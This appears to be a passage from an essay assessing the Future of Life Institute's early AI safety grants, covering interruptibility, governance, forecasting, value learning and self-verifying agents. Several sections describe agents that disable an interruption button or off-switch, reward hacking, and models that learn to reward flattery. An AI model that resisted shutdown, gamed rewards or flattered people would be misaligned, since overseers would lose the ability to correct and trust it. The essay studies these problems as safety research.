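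Sarsa needs only a small change so that, after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealized agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They presented this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

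The counterexample shows that such resistance is not inevitable, but it offers limited reassurance about real systems. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. They describe only what the agent does in the limit, so it could still avoid the button for a long time while learning. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers chose the right rewards, and left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safe.

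*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent on a grid must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can first step on a button that disables the interruption. The paper lists both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Developers have since relied heavily on policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning does not cover much of the training that matters most today.

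In *New paper* (2016), MIRI welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction. FHI counted more than a hundred press articles about the paper. However, Orseau and Armstrong would probably have written it without FLI's grant. Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong held a fellowship named after another donor, Alexander Tamas. They thank Tamas in their acknowledgements and do not mention FLI.

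### Governance research and the end of FHI

The center probably had more influence on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. In 2016, Carrick Flynn of FHI and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI. By the end of the year, the group had 11 research members and more than 30 volunteers. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and founded its Governance of AI Program.

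Kumar's page, which FLI later updated, describes this program as the main one to evolve from Bostrom's center. In March 2018 the program published a report on China's AI strategy. Around that time Jade Leung, one of its researchers, said the team did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough for the near term. The program grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the Philosophy Faculty's administrative restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

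FLI helped fund the start of this work, but larger grants paid for much of its growth. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, while FLI gave about £1 million for the center at both universities. The center gave Dafoe colleagues and a base at Oxford before the larger grants arrived, though he might have found support for his research without it.

In December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that the University of Cambridge had won just over $15 million for a ten-year Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FLI's grant probably made little difference to this award, which came only five months after FLI named its winners and was based on a proposal developed by researchers at CSER, although Kumar lists the new centre among the ongoing projects of Bostrom's center. CSER and the Leverhulme centre later set up a joint program, AI: Futures and Responsibility,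 on the long-term effects of AI.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Philosophy Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and the lead researchers gradually left. FHI never spent a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames the Faculty's bureaucracy. He recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. He acknowledges that his history is not impartial, and he does not give the Faculty's reasons. The closure is weak evidence against FLI's grant, which had ended years earlier, and the governance team had already left. In March 2025, Oxford received about $5.4 million for a program in technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures'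 *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

### AI Impacts and the other forecasting projects

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which tried to work out when advanced AI would arrive and how suddenly, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported another $8,700 from FHI and expected the two grants to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

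Grace's team compared the brain with supercomputers to estimate when hardware would be powerful enough to run something as complex as a brain. They measured both in traversed edges per second, a benchmark for how fast a computer can follow the connections in a large network. The benchmark suits this comparison because signals in the brain also travel along connections between cells. The team also collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies. If such jumps are rare, a sudden leap in AI is less likely, and people will probably have more time to prepare.

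AI Impacts continued after the grant ended, and in 2017 it published figures on safety spending that are still the main record of how small the field was in 2014. By the end of 2016, Grace, Dafoe and John Salvatier had also completed a new survey of AI experts' predictions. FLI deserves only part of the credit, because FHI and others supported the same people. But the $49,310 grant kept a small project going when it had hardly any other income, and Grace wrote that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support".

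The other forecasting grants had produced less after a year. Seth Baum received $100,000 to model how people might build superintelligence. He planned to use fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Baum and two colleagues presented their work to risk analysts in 2015, and one of those colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy, published a classification of the ways an AI system could become dangerous.

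Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to calculate which kinds of safety research would do the most good per dollar. Direct work on safety is worth more if human-level AI is close, but theory and training people may be worth more if it is distant, since a larger field can do the direct work later. He planned to estimate the probability of each case partly by asking experts. By June 2016 he had decided that his model should also distinguish futures in which one AI developer gains a decisive advantage from those in which none does. Bart Selman at Cornell received $24,950 to study whether computational complexity theory implies limits on how far and how fast AI could advance beyond human intelligence.

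### Weapons, liability and ethics

Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that use AI. The phrase means that a person should exercise real judgment over the use of force, not just approve whatever target a machine proposes. FLI had asked for work on this in its call for proposals, and in July 2015 it published an open letter against autonomous weapons that gathered over 22,000 signatures. None of the 43 publications on FLI's first list of results is Roff's, but the list is only a selection, so it does not settle what her project achieved.

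Peter Asaro of The New School in New York received $116,974 to work on legal liability. If a household robot that learns from experience injures a visitor, the manufacturer may have been unable to predict what the robot would learn, the owner may have done nothing careless, and the visitor cannot sue the robot because it has no legal standing. Asaro planned to separate the causal, legal and moral senses in which a machine can be an agent, and then propose rules for compensation. He had promised a book, and by mid-2016 he had published a conference paper on the liability problem and spoken at nine events, including two blockchain workshops.

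Michael Wooldridge at Oxford received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI researchers, modeled on those that medical researchers follow. His colleague Paula Boddington wrote about how AI differs from other subjects with ethical codes, and the team held a one-day workshop in June 2016. Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 to study taxes in an increasingly automated economy. More automation may put more people out of work and so require higher taxes on those who still earn, but higher taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. Webb wanted to find the tax policy that best balanced the need for revenue against this discouragement over several decades.

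These projects were useful to law and economics whether or not AI ever exceeded human abilities, which makes them harder to judge as safety grants. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects in the round but did not name them. Its staff thought it somewhat likely that at least some would have gone ahead without FLI, and unlikely that Open Philanthropy would have funded them directly. They had reviewed the projects only briefly and had little confidence in this view. Their view also concerned the projects' fit with Open Philanthropy's priorities, and does not imply that the research was poor.

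### Workshops and training

The largest of the four conference and education grants was $180,000 for Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale. He planned three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, for people from different fields who were often unaware of one another's work on controlling AI. Twenty-five people attended the first in April 2016, including representatives of the US Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and two engineering and AI societies. Russell and Selman, who had FLI grants of their own, were among the four chairs. For the second workshop, that autumn, the organizers invited some scientists who had never worked on the problem. The field most needed new people, but FLI's early results do not show whether any of these scientists went on to work on it.

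Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. He chose the city so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies could attend.

The other two grants were for training. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches methods for avoiding errors in reasoning, received $111,757, with Anna Salamon leading the project. She planned a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students and postdoctoral researchers, followed by regular contact with them, at about $2,500 per participant. Salamon argued that even very intelligent people make predictable mistakes in thinking about the risks of AI, and that practice in overcoming such biases had been crucial to the field's progress. This was a claim about the experience of the field's early leaders, many of whom knew CFAR well. The proposal's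 public summary cites no trial of the training.

SPARC, a summer program that CFAR ran for exceptionally gifted high-school students, received $88,050 through Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. It recruited students such as International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. They would study AI and related subjects, learn about cognitive biases and consider careers that do a lot of good, including AI safety research. Two of the classes would be about AI's effects on society.

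Both programs had close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants in the round to people or organizations in that movement, and thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the money. It still expected the CFAR and SPARC grants to be valuable, and by April 2017 had made separate grants to both. Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers, so it was not a detached judge. The best test of the programs would be to compare how many of their students went into safety research with how many similar students did so without attending. FLI's first list of results doesn't include these figures, and in 2016 most of the high-school students would still have been years away from choosing a career.

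## Three projects on learning what people want

Three of the computer science grants paid for work on value alignment. Stuart Russell received $342,727, Owain Evans of FHI $227,212, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, $50,000. All three proposed that a system should learn its goals from people, because designers who write a goal down usually leave something out. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, imagines a household robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the owner's cat because nobody has told it that the cat has sentimental value.

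### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns behavior that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop around 2000, the system instead watches someone act and infers the reward function that person seems to be pursuing.

To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. The usual assumption is that people act optimally. Suppose a commuter can pay $5 for a toll road that takes 20 minutes, or drive for 35 minutes on a free road, and always takes the free road. If she is acting optimally, saving 15 minutes is worth less than $5 to her. If she isn't, she may value her time highly but not know the toll road exists.

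Even with this assumption, many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because a person who cared about nothing would be acting optimally whatever she did. The algorithms therefore need a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

Later versions allow for mistakes by assuming that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(αV), where V is the value of the action and α measures how reliably she chooses well. If two actions are worth 2 and 1 and α is 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and if α is 5, she picks the better one more than 99% of the time.

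Mistakes of this kind are random, so they tend to even out over many observations. The mistakes people actually make often don't even out, because people forget things, give in to temptation and fail at tasks that are too hard for them. Russell pointed out in his proposal that the lack of a cure for cancer is not evidence that people don't want one.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

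The main result of Russell's project appeared in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). They saw two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot whose owner wants coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself, rather than to make it for her. This is easy to fix by making the owner's reward the robot's goal.

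The second flaw is that efficient behavior can teach a robot poorly. A person who makes coffee as quickly as possible while a robot watches does not show it where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and it asked questions and tried the task itself. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for explanations, questions, or practice.

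Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the problem as a game for two players:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a value of θ, a parameter that stands for the person's preferences. The person sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. The person and the robot each choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the person's preferences. The robot's choices can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, so it cannot simply read θ off its rewards.
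4. The world moves to a new state, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The person teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises that total, though the rules require neither.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In this game, though, only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that covers every value of θ, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4". The person follows the rule, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action.

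This turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, which computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. With 100 world states and 10 values of θ, there are 1,000. The coordinator keeps a probability for each value of θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action:

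new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability of the person's action if θ is true

The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

The smaller problem can still be very hard. If the person has three possible actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator has 3^10 = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Its method also works when the person is not fully rational. But the coordinator is a mathematical device, and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, nobody can program real people to follow its rules. The reduction finds the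 best that a person and a robot could do if they agreed on a strategy in advance.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that acting optimally for oneself can be the wrong way to teach. A person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each on its own. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

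Suppose the person ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her right away. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. She has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same. A robot that expects this and sees two staples will conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its best response is to act as if θ were the average of that range, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

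That is a mistake if θ is really 0.49, because the person then likes the two items almost equally and would rather have 100 items than 90.

| Person makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.10 on the robot's. In general, the total is 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples, 92θ if she makes two paperclips, and 51 if she makes one of each. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554), which are the limits in the paper. The robot's responses remain the best ones given her new strategy, so neither player can do better by changing.

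The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and in this one the benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a simulation of a robot finding its way around a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. An instructive demonstration also visited other areas of high reward. To produce one, the program chose the path that maximized

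(reward along the path) − η × (squared difference between the features of this path and the features the robot would expect to see on average if it knew θ)

The features describe which parts of the grid a path passes through, and η sets how much reward to give up for the sake of teaching. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that saw instructive demonstrations estimated the reward more accurately and lost less reward when they acted alone. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be good but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from behavior it expects to be random, and it can't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path if it expects perfection.

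The "person" in these experiments was also a program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give instructive demonstrations but did not test this on people.

### A reason to leave the off-switch alone

Russell's group then used the same idea to study shutdown. A robot can either announce its plan, giving a person the chance to switch it off, or go ahead without asking. According to Kumar, the group showed that a robot with a fixed objective will disable its off-switch, while one that is unsure of the objective has a reason to leave the switch working.

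Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, and the person stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 6. Orseau and Armstrong had tried to keep interruptions from affecting what a machine learns. Here, the machine benefits from interruptions because they carry information.

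The benefit of waiting depends on the person's judgment. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead. A robot deciding when to defer to people therefore needs a good model of how often, and in what ways, they are wrong.

### Learning from people who procrastinate or hold false beliefs

Evans's project dealt with this problem directly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who make two kinds of systematic mistake. They can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open, and they can make plans they later abandon.

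The model explains abandoned plans by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d steps in the future by 1 + kd. The constant k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

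Evans and colleagues distinguished "naive" impatient people, who do not foresee that they will change their minds, from "sophisticated" ones, who do. In their main scenario, people walk around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

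In a simplified version of Alice's walk, k is 1, the donuts have a full value of 6 to her, and the donut store is 5 steps away and the café 8. At the start, the discounted value of the donuts is 6/6 = 1, and that of the café is its full value divided by 9. Alice set out for the café, so its full value must be above 9. Once the donuts are 1 step away and the café 4, the discounted value of the donuts is 6/2 = 3, and that of the café is its full value divided by 5. She then gave in and ate the donuts, so the café's full value must be below 15. The café is therefore worth more to her than the donuts, though an algorithm that ignored discounting would have concluded the opposite.

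In practice, k is unknown, and so is whether the person discounts at all. Evans and colleagues had the algorithm try many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, type and random error, and calculate how likely the observed walk would be under each one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination. They wrote the model as a short computer program, which makes it fairly easy to add other biases.

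The results often left several explanations open. In one scenario, Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding donuts, or she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. In another, a person eats at a donut store twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the donut visits could be lapses while the trip to the café looked like a deliberate effort to avoid temptation.

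### The comparison with human judgments

Evans and colleagues had no direct way to check these answers, since the people in the scenarios were imaginary. They used the judgments of real people as their standard, on the grounds that most of us are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations. They ran three experiments:

- They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's walk, after earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
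- They asked 71 others, who had no such background, to explain one of the walks in their own words. The model and the participants agreed on which three explanations were the most likely. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.
- They showed 50 people the three meals and asked which place the person preferred. The café was the choice of 54%, compared with the model's 59%.

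The first two experiments are good evidence that people take biases and false beliefs into account when they explain behavior. The third is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points on the 54%, so the true figure could be below half. Even that margin seems too small, because a 95% margin for 50 people giving one answer each would be about 14 points. The two figures also measure different things, since all 50 participants would have chosen the café if each had been 59% sure that the person preferred it. The result still suggests that people don't just count visits, because the person went to the donut store twice as often.

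Human judgment is also a questionable standard, because if people share mistaken ideas about one another, a model that matches their judgments will repeat their mistakes. Evans and colleagues' priorities included finding a better standard and moving to more realistic problems.

### Christiano's proposal: predict what the person would have decided

Christiano proposed that a capable system do what a human operator would have decided if asked, without inferring a complete set of preferences. His summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), compares two other ways of running such a system, and his proposal falls between them. A person can approve every decision, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive as the system improves, or the system can pursue a goal on its own, which is efficient but dangerous if the goal is wrong.

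For example, an assistant that handles 1,000 emails a day might ask its owner about 10 of them and use her answers to predict what she would say about the other 990. Christiano identified two difficulties and planned to study both. The system could predict wrongly and do harm, and some decisions would be too complex for the owner to judge without help, so even a perfect prediction of her answer would be a poor guide.

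After overhead, the grant left Christiano about $42,500, less than the cost of one graduate student for a year. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* mentions that he was considering how to supervise increasingly powerful AI, but lists no papers from his grant.

### The link to training from human feedback

The proposal resembles a method that Christiano became known for soon afterwards. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train a system by comparing examples of its behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the subject, describes a loop with three parts:

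1. The system acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a second model predicts.
2. People look at pairs of short clips of its behavior and say which they prefer.
3. The second model learns from these answers to predict reward more accurately.

Both approaches use a model of human judgment because a person can't check everything. The main difference is that the model in the 2015 proposal would predict the operator's decision, while the model in training from human feedback predicts how much people would like the result. Judgments of results are often easier to collect, because people can recognize a good backflip or summary without being able to produce one.

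NIST (2024), the US standards agency, credits Christiano with pioneering this method at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team. Christiano's *Publications* lists papers that applied it to language models in 2019, to summaries in 2020 and to whole books in 2021. The work on books addressed the second difficulty in his FLI proposal. Few people have time to read a book to check its summary, so the system summarized short passages and then summarized those summaries, which let people check one step at a time.

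FLI deserves little credit for this. Its grant shows that Christiano was thinking about a closely related problem in 2015, but there is no published evidence that it paid for the later method, which needed OpenAI's staff and computers. The grant is better evidence that FLI's reviewers could recognize a promising researcher.

### Can behavior reveal preferences at all?

The main objection to all this work is that behavior alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker's actions fit both a person who likes smoking and is acting rationally and a person who wants to stop but keeps giving in. A helpful machine should buy cigarettes for the first person and hide them from the second. Watching the smoker for longer would not show which explanation is right if both predict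 the same behavior.

Any behavior that is the best way to pursue a goal could also come from a person who wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice, or from a person who wants nothing and acts from habit. To rule out these explanations, a designer has to assume something about how people err. If the assumption is wrong, the system can become more confident in a false conclusion as it sees more data. Evans and Jacob Steinhardt wrote an essay on this problem, which Evans lists as "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning".

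One reply is to take the assumptions from psychology, as Evans's project did. Researchers have studied hyperbolic discounting for decades, so it is a better starting point than perfect rationality. But the conclusions still depend on the designer's assumptions. The model's 59% for the café, for instance, rises if the designer assumes large random errors are less likely. Psychology also can't determine which choices count as mistakes. Someone who eats the donut may be giving in to temptation, or may have decided that the plan to eat at the café was too strict.

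The cooperative game suggests another reply, which is that a machine can ask the smoker whether she wants to quit instead of relying on watching her. What people say can often rule out explanations that fit their actions. But people also misreport what they want, and a robot that treats an action as a lesson needs an accurate idea of how people teach. If it mistakes an ordinary action for a deliberate demonstration, it will learn the wrong thing.

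*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences are easier to identify when they make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. At exactly 20% she is indifferent, so 0.2 times the harm of missing the disease must equal 0.8 times the harm of treating a healthy patient. She therefore considers a missed case four times as bad. If every patient were obviously sick or obviously healthy, an observer could learn nothing about this ratio from her decisions. With uncertainty, an observer can sometimes recover the preference exactly, even if the decisions are not optimal. But these results cover only a single trade-off between two kinds of mistake, which is far simpler than everything a person cares about.

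The objection also applies to training from human feedback. The usual version assumes that if two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, people prefer the first with probability e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). This is the formula for random mistakes from inverse reinforcement learning, with α set to 1. If people consistently prefer answers that flatter them, the model will learn to assign higher rewards to flattering answers.

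The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out machines learning useful things about what people want. People use imperfect assumptions every day to infer what others want, and they correct themselves when someone complains. The danger is greatest when a system acts on a wrong conclusion before anyone can correct it, or when people can't tell it is wrong.

### What FLI's money paid for

The acknowledgements in the two main papers show that FLI's money was mixed with other funding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank five funders for the paper on the cooperative game: FLI, Russell's new center at Berkeley, the Berkeley Deep Drive center, a DARPA program on scientific discovery and another US defense contract. Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, also had an NSF fellowship. In 2014 Russell had doubted that DARPA or the NSF would fund long-term safety, yet both helped to pay for this paper,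 though through programs with other purposes.

FLI's list credits Russell's grant with two other papers. One was about robots that infer a human partner's goal while they work together. The other made a planning algorithm more efficient by grouping similar situations, so that a machine could look further ahead. This second paper fits the part of Russell's proposal about machines with limited time to think, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary research on making AI more capable, which FLI had said it would not fund.

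The project also helped bring in new people. In spring 2016, Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "human-compatible AI" to about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, and the group continued to meet weekly.

FLI's part in Evans's work is easier to see. Its grant supported Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who wrote the paper on biased agents together. Goodman also had money from the US Navy, and he and Stuhlmüller had money from DARPA, but FLI is the only funder the paper names for Evans. But the grant can't have paid for the whole paper. A conference accepted it in fall 2015, soon after FLI's first payments, so the researchers had probably done much of the work already.

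According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a second paper extended the work to people who plan only a short way ahead, and showed that algorithms which assume optimal behavior can make arbitrarily large errors about them. Evans then led the writing of a free online textbook, agentmodels.org, for readers who knew some mathematics and programming but little about AI. Daniel Filan, a research assistant, and John Salvatier, a software engineer, helped write the book and its software. Evans hoped it would draw people into AI safety, as MIRI's online writing had done. Stuhlmüller planned to use it at a DARPA summer school.

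### The three approaches in 2025 and 2026

Training from human feedback has had by far the most practical influence of the three approaches. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and AI companies still use it in 2026, together with rewards based on checks a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests. Christiano's second difficulty has become more pressing, because systems now produce work that the people supervising them struggle to judge.

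The cooperative game remains mainly a research topic. In 2025, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan used a version of it to train an assistant that helps a person build houses in Minecraft without knowing the plan in advance. This problem is much larger than the one with paperclips and staples, but still much less open-ended than the work that language models do.

Evans moved away from inverse reinforcement learning. According to Evans (2020), his first FLI grant ran until 2018, and he and Stuhlmüller then received another $225,000 from FLI for a project lasting until 2021. Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* calls inverse reinforcement learning "arguably not safely scalable", because a system might stop serving people's interests once it could outthink its overseer. The new project built on a later idea of Christiano's, in which a person supervises a system with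 help from earlier versions of it, so that the overseer improves as the system does.

By 2025 Evans was studying language models. One of his papers that year, "School of Reward Hacks", reported that models trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways.

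## Three projects on agents that reason about and change themselves

A system that has learned what people want could stop acting on it after rewriting its own code. Three of the computer science grants dealt at least partly with this danger. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received $250,000, Bas Steunebrink at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA $196,650, and Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, $36,750. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), Kumar's project was a collaboration with Fallenstein. Both of them relied on mathematical logic, which Steunebrink thought was the wrong tool. (Ramana Kumar is not the Revathi Kumar who wrote FLI's profiles of its grant winners.)

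### Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its successor

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes a two-part design for an agent that acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. A "suggester", which can be complicated and untrustworthy, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is no worse than some default. A simple "verifier" checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

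Now suppose this agent wants to replace itself with a more capable agent of the same design. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because that would take the successor's abilities. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Anything the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

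If an agent and its successor use the same logic, the agent can't prove that everything the successor proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later generalized this result by showing that if such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ.

Gödel's result is the case where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

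For the agent, φ is "this action is safe". Unless the agent can already prove φ itself, it cannot prove that a successor's proof of φ would be reliable. So it would have to check every future action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it produces a similar or better version of itself, which does the same in turn.

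An agent can get around the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker logic. A system called T100 can prove that everything T99 proves is true, T99 can do the same for T98, and so on. This is consistent, but the agent runs out of logics after 100 successors. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although the change was meant to be an improvement.

### A theorem prover that reasons about its own logic

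Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, tried to do better in HOL4, a program that checks proofs written in higher-order logic (HOL). They worked with two copies of the logic. "Outer HOL" is the one HOL4 uses, and "inner HOL" is a formal description of the same logic inside it. Their method has three steps:

1. Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that satisfies its axioms.
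2. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a model in which a given statement means the same in inner HOL as in outer HOL. The program starts with the smallest parts of the statement and produces a proof that the meanings match.
3. If inner HOL proves the statement, it is true in this model, and therefore true in outer HOL.

This does not contradict Gödel, because outer HOL assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists and inner HOL does not. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that you can't build a set of that size by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory.

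An agent could use this version only once, since its successor would lack the assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore implemented an extension called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it allows, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

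for every t, if C(t) then Safe(t, v)

Suppose someone wants to show that the current version is safe for three updates and has already checked its behavior before any update. Any version v that it installs comes with the required proof, which shows that v is safe for two further updates if C(2) holds. Going from "v has a proof" to "v is safe" requires one extra cardinal, so the conclusion needs C(3). Installing v is one update, so if v is safe for two more, the current version is safe for three. This proves "if C(3) then Safe(3, current version)", which has the same form as the original requirement. Every version can therefore require the same proof from the next without the logic getting weaker.

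The argument still assumes that C(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this would follow from a still larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists also use. An engineer could probably accept that assumption, but defining "safe" for a system that acts in the world is much harder.

The program was about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. MIRI reported that writing it exposed difficulties that the pen-and-paper theory had not, mainly because HOL lets one symbol apply to many types of object. The paper was one of five results that MIRI later sent to Open Philanthropy for review. FLI's grant paid for the paper's continuation, not the original paper. In the continuation, the two planned to build toy agents that used the method.

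### The unfinished robot

The toy agents were to run in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted a robot that could turn itself into another robot of the same design and prove the new one was safe. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot always survived. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) gives a second aim, to encourage the developers of theorem provers to support this kind of reasoning.

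By January 2017 the researchers had described Botworld in formal logic and designed the agent, but had only partly proved it correct. Their library for model polymorphism and Candle, a self-verifying theorem prover that the agent needed, were both unfinished.

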